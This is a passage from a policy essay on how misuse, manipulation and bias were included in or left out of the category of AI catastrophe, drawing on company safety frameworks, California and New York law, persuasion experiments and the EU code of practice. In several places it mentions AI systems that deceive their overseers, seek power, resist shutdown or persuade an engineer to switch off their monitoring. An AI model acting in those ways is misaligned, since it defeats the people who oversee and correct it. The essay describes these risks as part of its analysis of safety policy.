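The last two involve malicious people. Hackers might steal the system, or a terrorist group might build one, hoping to threaten its enemies. But even then, the harm comes from a machine that nobody, including the terrorists, can control.

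None of the five involves someone using an obedient AI system to make a virus. Critch and Krueger mentioned bioterrorism, climate change and nuclear winter as separate ways for humanity to die out, but put all three aside to concentrate on AI. They wrote about extinction rather than catastrophes in general partly because nearly everyone agrees that human survival matters. Nothing suggests that they planned to widen the definition later, as Best says advocates sometimes do, though they invited readers to apply their methods to lesser catastrophes.

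Deliberate harm came first on the list that Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, drew up two years later. Their eight "speculative hazards" were:

1. Weaponization: people turn AI to destructive ends.
2. Enfeeblement: people hand over so much to machines that they can no longer govern themselves.
3. Eroded epistemics: misinformation or manipulative systems make people less rational.
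4. Proxy misspecification: a system pursues a faulty objective too hard.
5. Value lock-in: one powerful group's values become permanent.
6. Emergent functionality: a system develops abilities that nobody expected.
7. Deception: a system misleads the people in charge of it.
8. Power-seeking: a system gathers power because power helps with most goals.

Hendrycks and Mazeika called weaponization a possible "on-ramp" to other existential risks. They did not argue that an attack using AI would wipe out humanity by itself. This fitted their view of accidents. They pointed out that safety engineers no longer look for a single root cause of each disaster, because hurried managers, weak rules and missed warnings all contribute. They concluded that AI researchers shouldn't have to prove a direct link between their work and a particular catastrophe. That is sensible advice about accidents, but it makes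 the category of existential risk very easy to widen, since almost anything bad can contribute indirectly to something worse. However, they separated current risks from future ones, and gave deepfake detection as an example of work on current risks that researchers already took seriously.

In 2023 Hendrycks and Mazeika, by then at the Center for AI Safety, wrote a longer account for general readers with a colleague. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted the dangers into four categories by cause:

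- **Malicious use** is intentional. It covers bioterrorism, the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents, and the use of AI for propaganda, censorship and surveillance.
- **AI race** covers competitive pressure, including autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare, mass unemployment and growing dependence on machines.
- **Organizational risks** are accidental, such as a leaked or stolen model at a company with poor safety habits.
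- **Rogue AIs** covers systems that pursue flawed goals, seek power or deceive people.

The danger that Critch and Krueger had written about was now mostly in the fourth category. The four causes have little in common except how bad the results could be. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about devastating consequences for vast numbers of people, and they counted both extinction and a permanent dystopia as existential catastrophes. If only the scale of the harm matters, it makes no difference whether a machine or a terrorist intended it.

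*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* begins its chapter on malicious use with Aum Shinrikyo, the cult whose members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people. It argues that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and equipment to make one. It puts that number at about 30,000 and suggests that AI assistants could multiply it many times over. It also cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-discovery system to favour toxic molecules. Within six hours, the system had proposed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons.

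This argument has two gaps. Someone still has to make the molecule a computer proposes. And the chance of a pandemic rises in proportion to the number of people able to cause one only if the newcomers are as likely to want one as the existing specialists, which nobody knows. The newcomers could easily be more likely to want one, since specialists have spent years working with colleagues who might notice.

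*Against racing to AGI* (2025) completely separates misuse from the original problem. A system as capable as a person in every domain might do exactly what its owner wanted, and the owner might want to rule the world. Researchers could therefore solve the problem that worried Bostrom and Yudkowsky and still face misuse. Solving it might even make misuse worse, because a reliable system would be more useful to a tyrant.

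In Best's terms this was domain expansion. AI-assisted bioterrorism became a kind of AI catastrophe, and people who studied AI catastrophe gained a say in it. Their subject now also included a danger that officials already feared, although none of these papers gives that as a reason for including it. Frame extension would have left AI-assisted bioterrorism as a separate problem, over which biosecurity specialists might have kept sole ownership.

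### What changed on LessWrong

Existential-risk advocates have argued for years on LessWrong, the web forum that Yudkowsky founded, so its posts give broader evidence than a few papers of whether other people changed their minds. Researchers collected 884 of its posts about AI risk and alignment from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

They first read a small sample closely and found two ways of describing the danger. In "abstract" posts, it came from a machine's own agency, as with the paperclips. In "tangible" posts, it came from people misusing existing systems, for example to write malware or build bombs. The researchers then wrote 32 example sentences of each kind and used a language model to measure which set each post resembled more. On 40 posts that people had sorted, the program's classifications matched their final decisions 85% of the time.

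The share of posts about tangible dangers rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT to 39.5% afterwards. The researchers think this overstates the change, because most posts mix the two kinds of danger. When they dropped the posts that were hardest to classify and scored the rest on a sliding scale, the average still moved by about 0.4 standard deviations. The release of GPT-4 the following March had a smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the clearest posts. Most members wrote about both kinds of danger, so the rise did not come from a new faction.

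But one of the example sentences for tangible risk mentions ChatGPT by name, so posts written after its release may have matched the tangible examples partly because they discussed the same product. A post about tricking a chatbot also doesn't necessarily treat misuse as a catastrophe. The results suggest that members talked more about misuse once a popular system was available, but roughly three posts in five still focused more on the machine's own goals.

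### How a frontier safety framework works

A company that takes on a danger has to turn it into instructions for its staff. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) and reported that all three follow the same steps. The company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, tests whether a model is near the threshold, and says what it will do if so. A later edition covers twelve companies.

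Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, with thresholds for weapons and for AI that does research by itself, according to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies. OpenAI followed that December. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), shows how the steps work for biological weapons:

1. The capability is helping people to create biological or chemical weapons.
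2. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives meaningful help to a novice, meaning anyone with basic technical training, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares this with what the novice could have done using the tools available in 2021. The "Critical" threshold is higher: the model could help an expert to develop a dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without anyone's help.
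3. OpenAI tests its models during development and before release.
4. At High, the company must have safeguards against misuse before release, as well as protection against theft of the model. At Critical, it must stop developing the model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The cybersecurity thresholds work the same way. The High threshold covers a model that can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The Critical threshold covers one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

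These duties depend on the company. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, though a board committee oversees them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. A company can also revise its thresholds. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, explaining that it wanted to match the danger more closely.

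OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. The route to harm must be plausible, the capability measurable, the harm severe, the outcome impossible with the tools of 2021, and the damage either immediate or irreparable. Biological weapons meet all five fairly easily. An epidemic is sudden, everyone would recognise it as a disaster, and a company can test what a model knows about viruses without waiting for anyone to use that knowledge. Much the same is true of computer attacks, which testers can try on a simulated network. In both cases the dangerous ability belongs to the model, so a developer can look for it in a laboratory. It is harder to test whether a system will help a government watch its citizens, because that depends much more on the government than on the model.

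The companies' choices were not independent, either. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found that most published biological thresholds were slight variations on one test: whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise to obtain, make or use a biological threat. Companies may have agreed on this test because it is the right one, but they also read one another's documents, and OpenAI says its five criteria drew partly on Meta's framework.

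The five criteria fit the older fear of losing control of AI much less well. OpenAI fully tracked AI that improves itself, partly because people might lose control of it. But it put AI that copies itself and resists shutdown on a separate list of dangers that needed more research before the company could treat them the same way. By 2025 a company's framework could therefore impose firmer duties for a chatbot that helps a would-be poisoner than for an AI that resists shutdown.

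### Catastrophe in numbers

Frameworks were voluntary until legislators began to require them. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's briefing, New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and a rewritten version in March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

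The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
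- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York ended up with the same definition. Its first version set a higher threshold for deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The New York State Senate's amended text adds that a fall in share value does not count as lost property. California's definition had also changed in the legislature. The earlier wording appears in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* and in a California State Assembly committee analysis.

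| Text | People | Money | Limit on the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Immediate or impossible to put right |
| SB 53, earlier draft | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
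| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | A single incident |
| RAISE Act, first version | 100 or more deaths | $1 billion | Not given in Davis Wright Tremaine's summary |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | As in SB 53, but lost share value does not count | A single incident |

Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to attack a software company and then goes to bed. The agent breaks in by itself, spreads to the company's customers and wrecks their machines, causing $1.2 billion in damage. This very probably meets California's definition, because it is a single incident, nobody supervises the attack, and the damage is more than $1 billion.

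Suppose a gang uses the same model to imitate the voices of people's relatives and ask for emergency money. It takes $4,000 from each of 300,000 victims, which also comes to $1.2 billion. Theft by false pretence is on the list, so the law does not exclude fraud. But if the gang chooses the victims and directs the calls, the model is not acting without human oversight. Even if an agent ran everything alone, 300,000 thefts over several months would not obviously be "a single incident". The Act doesn't define the phrase, so a court might treat one campaign as one incident. The earlier draft would have been more likely to cover the fraud, since a long-running fraud is a natural example of a "scheme, or course of conduct".

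Because of the oversight condition, the attack in the first example might not have counted either if the criminal had stayed awake and directed the agent at every step. Weapons are the only case in which the definition clearly covers a model that helps a person who remains in charge. The loss of $1.2 billion in each example is also far below what OpenAI defines as severe harm.

### Three signs for weapons and cyberattacks

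Biological and chemical weapons clearly show the first two signs of inclusion, because legislators and companies name them and they trigger duties. California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework, and to publish summaries of their assessments when they release a model. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York allows 72 hours for most incidents and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published another document explaining how its practices matched SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice.

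Cyberattacks show the same two signs, though the laws name them more narrowly than the companies' frameworks do.

The third sign, research, is less clear. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) presents a test of dangerous knowledge and a method for removing it from a model. It includes a form that Hendrycks and Mazeika had designed, on which researchers explain how their work reduces existential risk. The paper's answer is that it addresses malicious use of language models to develop biological and cyber weapons. But such papers seem to be rare. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 2,182 about AI safety, of which 11 were mainly about testing for dangerous capabilities and one mainly about biological risk.

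The count probably understates the amount of research. Silva and Oduro gave each paper a single main topic, so a paper on removing a model's knowledge of viruses could be counted under another topic. Another 422 papers were about red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to see whether it will misbehave, and some of that work bears on misuse. AI companies and government institutes also publish many of their tests outside conferences. Still, someone who judged the field by its conference papers would not guess that biological weapons were among its main public concerns.

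### Did more capable models force the change?

A simpler explanation is that misuse came to be considered a catastrophic risk because AI became good enough to be dangerous. In December 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that these two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help, though nobody was actively defending it. On this view, the definitions changed because the technology did, and claims-makers had little to do with it.

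The dates don't support this. Hendrycks and Mazeika put weaponization on their list in June 2022, before ChatGPT. OpenAI had its first framework by the end of 2023, and in April 2025 it still judged that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not pose severe biological or cyber risks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that the company wrote the framework "well before" models reached their current abilities. OpenAI has reasons to present itself as far-sighted, but anyone can check the publication dates.

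Better models do explain why the duties began to matter. In June 2025 OpenAI strengthened its safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. It put the model in isolated testing environments, monitored it for risky actions and paused any internal work that did not meet the new security rules. Three years earlier such a rule would have required the company to do almost nothing, which may be one reason companies were willing to write it.

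A weaker version of the explanation is more plausible: people included misuse because they expected models to become capable of aiding it. They had some evidence, such as the toxic molecules reported in 2022, and participants at Bletchley thought models like GPT-4 already made attacks slightly easier. The expectation proved right, at least for computer attacks. But in 2022 and 2023 it was still a forecast, and somebody had to persuade companies and officials to act on it.

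Capability alone also can't explain what the category left out. Criminals could already use AI to write convincing scams or make fake sexual images. If the ability to do harm were enough, these uses would have been among the first entries. Models had to be capable of harm large and sudden enough to fit the definitions.

### The misuse that stayed outside

Of the misuses not usually treated as catastrophic risks, fraud comes closest. California's SB 53 names theft by false pretence, and Britain's AI Security Institute took on fraud in 2025, but as a crime rather than a catastrophe. Ordinary fraud existed long before 2021, so OpenAI's framework would normally exclude it because the risk isn't new. Most people who use AI for fraud also stay in control of the AI, so their thefts are hard to fit under SB 53, however large.

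Sexual deepfakes are even less likely to qualify as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. They can do lasting damage to the person depicted, but they don't kill people or destroy property, and they harm people one at a time, so separate cases don't count as a single incident. People who campaign against deepfakes may not mind, because a law written to address them can punish the person who made the image, whereas SB 53 would mostly require a company to publish documents. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out that most state laws on AI deal with bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers, and that the RAISE Act is unusual in concentrating on catastrophe.

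In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues listed state surveillance as a catastrophic risk, under malicious use, because a government that could watch and censor everyone might make its power permanent. This outcome is as severe as anything else on their list, and it could affect far more people than a chemical attack. But it happens gradually, officials may be acting legally, and a developer can't easily test for it before release. OpenAI did not make surveillance a tracked category, and it is not among the three kinds of conduct in SB 53. Silva and Oduro treat it as a topic in AI ethics.

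Both state laws also exclude the lawful activity of the federal government. State legislators have little power over federal agencies, so the exclusion may just be legal caution. But if Congress authorised a federal programme to monitor the whole population with a frontier model, the programme could not count as a catastrophic risk under either law.

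## How misinformation and manipulation were partly included

Suppose somebody uses AI to fake a recording of a candidate admitting to fraud, and a million people hear it the week before an election. An election official would see false content that might mislead voters, and would want to label it, take it down and publish a correction. Someone who studies AI catastrophe might see an early case of machines steering what a whole population believes, and might worry that such a population could not govern itself for long, let alone govern AI.

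The official's description is older, and the problem it describes already has owners, including journalists, fact-checkers and social media moderators. The other description is about what a model can do to people's minds, which a developer can try to test before release. Persuasion and manipulation were partly included in the catastrophe category because of this second description.

### How propaganda became a threat to survival

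"Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter published in March 2023, asked whether people should let machines fill their sources of information with propaganda. It put this question alongside one about losing control of civilisation, without explaining how propaganda might lead to that loss. A reader could take the line about propaganda as a familiar complaint about fake news or as part of the warning about superhuman machines.

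Hendrycks and Mazeika had suggested a connection the year before with the third hazard on their list, "eroded epistemics", meaning a decline in how well people form their beliefs. They feared that highly persuasive AI systems or a flood of misinformation would make humanity less rational. They also wrote that the institutions with the most influence over AI need to be informed and prudent. Together these points form an argument that AI makes people worse at judging what is true, which leads them to make bad collective decisions, including some about dangers that could destroy them.

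Their general formula for risk shows how a harm can contribute to a catastrophe without causing one directly:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability ÷ Ability to cope

For a dangerous new virus, the hazard is how deadly it is, exposure is how many people it reaches, and vulnerability is how easily it makes them ill. If AI propaganda persuades half the population to refuse a vaccine, it makes people more vulnerable without making the virus deadlier. A government that nobody believes will also find it harder to cope. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the formula notional, and its multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact, so nobody can use it to calculate how much a given amount of propaganda adds to the risk of extinction.

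The argument is reasonable but too broad, because it also applies to bad schools and partisan television. Both make people worse at judging evidence, and few people would call either an existential risk. Eroded epistemics belongs in the catastrophe category only if AI would damage people's judgement far more than these do, and for a long time. An AI that is good at persuasion could also talk people out of false beliefs.

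This domain expansion let existential-risk advocates claim a subject that AI ethics scholars and disinformation researchers already worked on. Companies then had to decide whether to accept that claim.

### OpenAI adds persuasion and removes it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made persuasion one of four tracked categories of catastrophic risk, along with cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of human effort, and that a model could make it almost free. It compared a model's persuasiveness with human examples at four levels:

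- **Low:** a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source, or a conversation with an ordinary person.
- **High:** a "country-wide change agent", who could dramatically affect elections.
- **Critical:** content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest.

OpenAI promised not to release a model that still scored High with safeguards in place, and not to develop one further if it still scored Critical. The same rules applied to persuasion as to biological weapons. The High level reflects the older worry about elections, but OpenAI's explanation of Critical, which mentions "controlling nation-states", is much closer to the idea that people could lose the ability to govern themselves.

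In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion as a category from its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. The framework itself gives three reasons for dropping persuasion. First, OpenAI already prohibited people from using its products to manipulate political views, and it investigated influence operations. Second, many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, such as laws and technical standards that help people trace where an image or video came from. Third, persuasion did not meet the company's criteria for inclusion.

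OpenAI didn't explain which of its five criteria persuasion failed, but severity and speed are more likely than measurability or novelty. A stolen election doesn't necessarily kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and beliefs usually change slowly enough for somebody to respond. Persuasion is probably measurable, because researchers can ask people what they think before and after they talk to a model. Propaganda existed long before 2021, but it can count as a new risk under the criteria if AI makes it much cheaper or larger in scale, which was OpenAI's original reason for worrying about persuasion.

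OpenAI already had a money threshold in 2023, when it defined catastrophe partly as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it chose its categories then as "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine. This allowed it to include a capability that only helps to bring a disaster about, which is how Hendrycks and Mazeika thought of eroded epistemics. By 2025 OpenAI wanted to trace a path from each capability to severe harm, which was harder to do for persuasion.

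The removal also shifted responsibility toward customers. The old rules would have required OpenAI to hold back a sufficiently persuasive model, while the new ones prohibit customers from using a model for political campaigning or lobbying, and OpenAI tries to catch those who do. Car makers similarly preferred regulating drivers to regulating cars. The new approach isn't necessarily weaker, because a usage policy applies to every model immediately, whereas the old threshold would have had no effect until a model became extraordinarily persuasive. But a usage policy does little about a model that manipulates people without being asked to.

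Some of the old category stayed in the framework under other names. In 2023 OpenAI had included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). In 2025 deception reappeared in a research category about models that undermine their own safeguards, and social engineering in one about models that can carry out long attacks alone. OpenAI therefore still studied a model's ability to deceive its overseers as a possible severe risk, but handled its influence on voters elsewhere. Existential-risk advocates had worried about models deceiving their overseers long before ChatGPT.

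Not all the advocates welcomed the change. The LessWrong post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that OpenAI no longer treated persuasion even as a research category, as it did nuclear weapons. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that experts were split over the decision.

### Google adds manipulation

Google did the opposite five months later. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, Google's term for the point at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it, even with true statements, to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

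A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests involving human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) later described the procedure. Researchers measure people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model given less explicit steering. Afterwards they measure attitudes again, observe what people do, and tell them about the experiment. They separately assess whether manipulation works and how readily the model attempts it. Measuring how readily a model attempts manipulation could reveal a problem that a ban on political campaigning would miss.

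The newest version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps the manipulation level but marks it as exploratory. If a model reached it, Google would have to develop and test safeguards, write a safety case (a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and get internal approval before releasing the model outside the company. Google recommends the same protection against theft as for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, but argues against anything much more expensive, because harm from manipulation would come more slowly and society could defend itself. If OpenAI also excluded persuasion because its harms come more slowly, the two companies drew different conclusions from the same feature of the problem.

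Google also introduced lower thresholds in April 2026 to catch less extreme dangers sooner. They cover weapons and the risk of a model escaping human control, but not manipulation. A model that changed many people's minds without causing severe harm would therefore not trigger any of the new duties.

A month later, manipulation returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists it as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and mentions influence operations and election interference. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation but the European code of practice does, so the European code is the more likely reason OpenAI included it.

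OpenAI set out tiers of danger for the other three risks but none for manipulation. It was still working out how to assess manipulation, and thought that monitoring a model after release would often work better than testing it beforehand. When it published the new document, OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, but its plans concerned monitoring, alignment and security, and it did not mention persuasion.

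| Date | Decision | Effect on the catastrophe category |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI tracks persuasion, with limits on release and development | Expansion |
| April 2025 | OpenAI removes persuasion and relies on usage rules, investigations and support for new laws | Contraction, with reassignment to ordinary policy |
| September 2025 | Google adds a threshold for harmful manipulation | Expansion |
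| April 2026 | Google keeps the threshold as exploratory, without a lower one | No change |
| May 2026 | OpenAI names harmful manipulation in a document for regulators, without tiers | Expansion in name, with few duties |

### What the persuasion experiments measured

Whether manipulation belongs in the category depends partly on how persuasive AI is. By 2026, researchers had much better evidence about this than OpenAI had when it wrote its first framework.

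*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which people rated their agreement with statements about British politics before and after talking to a model that argued for a position the researchers had assigned. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% (2.94 percentage points) more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model, which implies that the conversation shifted agreement by about ten points and the message by about seven. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

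Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI was more persuasive than elite competitive debaters. They then compared it with 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically had about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI moved it by 5.9 points more. The gap was wider for donations to charity, which the canvassers raised by 6.6 percentage points and the AI by between 16.6 and 26. People who talked to the AI rated it above the canvassers on all seven qualities the researchers expected to encourage giving, including emotional appeal and information about what a donation achieves.

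Everyone in that comparison communicated by text, which probably suits a language model better than a canvasser used to talking to people in person. Still, the result exceeds OpenAI's old Medium level, which was the persuasiveness of an ordinary person's conversation. It is hard to tell whether the result would have counted as High, because OpenAI never specified how many points a "country-wide change agent" moves. If OpenAI had kept persuasion as a tracked category, it might have had to settle that question before releasing its newer models.

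The donations also matter because people often change their opinions without changing their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both and found that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour too.

People in these studies talked with a model that tried to persuade them. Anyone who wanted to sway an electorate this way would first have to get millions of people to talk with the model. At the rate of fading reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a ten-point shift would shrink to about four points within a month, and opponents could use AI to argue the other way in the meantime.

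A four-point effect could still decide a close election if it carried over from policy opinions to votes. The experiments therefore support the older worry about elections more than the newer one about losing self-government. They also measured what people believed, gave or did, whereas eroded epistemics is a claim about how well people reason. Somebody can change their mind about a tax without becoming worse at judging evidence. To test the claim, researchers would have to follow people for years and check whether those who relied on AI became easier to fool.

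It's also unclear how any of this would lead to the severe harm in Google's definition. The obvious danger may be a model that persuades one person with unusual power, such as an engineer who can switch off its monitoring. Average effects on the public are weak evidence about that danger. People who fear losing control of AI have more reason to worry about it than people who study elections do.

### Why fewer people wanted to own "misinformation"

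In the United States, the older description of the problem had meanwhile become politically dangerous. In April 2022 the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board. Critics compared it to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The department paused the board within three weeks and abolished it that August. Republicans in Congress then investigated academics who had alerted social media companies to false posts about elections. One of their targets, the Stanford Internet Observatory, ended its election work.

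On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order accusing the previous administration of violating free speech under the pretence of fighting misinformation. That April, the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American university research, cancelled grants for research on misinformation. In July, the administration told NIST to take misinformation out of its guide to AI risks. This continued a campaign that had begun well before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

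Trump's supporters reasonably objected that whoever owns the problem of misinformation gets some say over what counts as false, and that officials are sometimes wrong. But as a result, a researcher who used the word "misinformation" could lose a grant or receive a subpoena. Ownership had become risky, which in Gusfield's account is a good reason to avoid it.

"Manipulation" and "persuasion" are safer words than "misinformation" because a company can measure how far a model moves people's opinions without deciding whether those opinions are correct. These words also make the problem look more like a technical property of the model, which safety researchers and companies are well placed to test. Disinformation researchers know more about how false stories spread and whom they hurt, but that knowledge is less useful in a test of one person talking to one model.

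The change of wording left out the deluge of misinformation, which Hendrycks and Mazeika had worried about as well as persuasive machines. Thousands of careless articles written by AI may persuade nobody of anything in particular but still make it harder to find out what happened. The company thresholds would miss this damage because they measure a model's influence on the people it addresses.

The evidence doesn't show that American politics dictated the companies' choices. OpenAI was already using the word "persuasion" in 2023, under President Biden. It dropped the category three months after Trump's order, which may not be a coincidence, but Google added manipulation later that year under the same administration.

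### Three signs for manipulation

Manipulation shows the first sign of inclusion in only some company documents and laws. Google lists it among severe risks. OpenAI names it in its document for regulators but does not make it a tracked category in its main framework. The California and New York laws do not include it in the conduct they define as catastrophic.

The second sign is weaker. Google's framework commits the company to testing for manipulation and to holding back a model that reaches the threshold until someone has approved the safeguards. But Google defines the threshold so loosely that it has a lot of freedom to decide when a model has reached it. OpenAI mostly commits to monitoring how people use a model once it is on sale.

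Research is the clearest case of the three. Google DeepMind links its experiments directly to its threshold, and Britain's AI Security Institute took part in the study of canvassers and debaters. Safety researchers can now build careers studying persuasion within their field.

False content as such has made much less progress toward inclusion. The forger who fakes a recording of the candidate doesn't need an unusually persuasive model, only one that can copy a voice. Google could find that the model was well below the company's manipulation threshold and release it, and the election official would still have to deal with the recording.

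## How bias was left out of the catastrophe category

In November 2024, manipulation and discrimination appeared next to each other on a draft European list of the gravest risks from AI. By July 2025, discrimination had been removed from the list but manipulation remained. Both harms can build up slowly, and neither requires a machine that escapes human control, so comparing them gives some idea of why bias was left out of the catastrophe category. Bias here means a system's tendency to treat some groups worse than others, and discrimination means the resulting unfair treatment.

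### Three drafts and a final code

The list was part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with one part of the AI Act. The Act requires developers whose models pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce it, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses such risk. The code's drafters had to specify which risks counted as systemic. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part in the drafting, under independent chairs appointed by the European Commission. Yoshua Bengio chaired one working group, and Marietje Schaake, who had chaired the Bletchley roundtable on AI in society, chaired another.

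The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six systemic risks: cyber-attacks, biological, chemical and similar weapons, loss of control, AI that automates AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and "large-scale discrimination". A company that signed would treat all six as systemic, so on paper bias had the same standing as biological weapons.

Even this draft disappointed the Centre for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, which complained that the drafters had favoured theoretical dangers of unclear likelihood over documented violations of people's rights (CDT, 2024). In *EU AI Act*, a set of comments, the model-sharing company Hugging Face warned that developers might neglect the better-evidenced risks, or handle them badly by testing a model without considering how people use it.

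The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed discrimination as one of five risks, but defined it more narrowly. It had to be large-scale and illegal, and it had to come from the model's own tendencies rather than deliberate misuse. The draft described two situations in which this could happen. Many organisations might use a biased model to make important decisions automatically, or they might build other products on it that inherited the bias. The draft also gave the criteria for its choices, including how fast a harm happens, whether anyone can reverse it, whether a few people or events can cause a great deal of it, and whether a developer can assess it.

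In March 2025 the drafters cut the compulsory list to four risks: weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asked companies to select any others that were "significant enough" to assess further. Discrimination was now among the optional risks, along with privacy, child sexual abuse material and risks to democracy. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that the new arrangement discouraged companies from looking for the optional risks. A company that did not select discrimination would never have to say how much of it was unacceptable, and its outside assessors had to check only the risks it had selected. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a member of three of the working groups, made a similar protest and also objected to weaker transparency rules.

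The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, came out that July. Every company that signs must assess the same four risks, but discrimination can enter by another route. Suppose thousands of employers use a new model to screen job applications, and it marks down people who write in a minority dialect. The developer would have to go through these steps:

1. It draws up a list of risks that could be systemic. The code gives risks to non-discrimination as one of the examples to draw on, so the developer can't simply forget about them.
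2. It examines the nature and sources of each risk. Discriminatory bias is on the code's list of possible sources.
3. It decides whether the risk really is systemic. To qualify, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the European market, and be able to spread at scale through products that use the model.
4. If the risk qualifies, the developer sets criteria for an acceptable level and may release the model only if it meets them.

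A developer that wanted to stop at the third step could point out that older and weaker models discriminate too. CDT had already answered this argument in its criticism of the third draft, which cited research on African American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against it. One dialect is limited evidence for a general rule, but the finding is evidence against the claim that bias has nothing to do with capability.

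OpenAI seems to have found nothing to add to the compulsory list, since its governance framework of May 2026 has the same four risks.

Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. He also joined other members in accusing the Commission of allowing last-minute changes that weakened risk assessment. Both reactions make sense, because companies now have to consider discrimination but also decide whether it counts.

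### Why the drafters changed their minds

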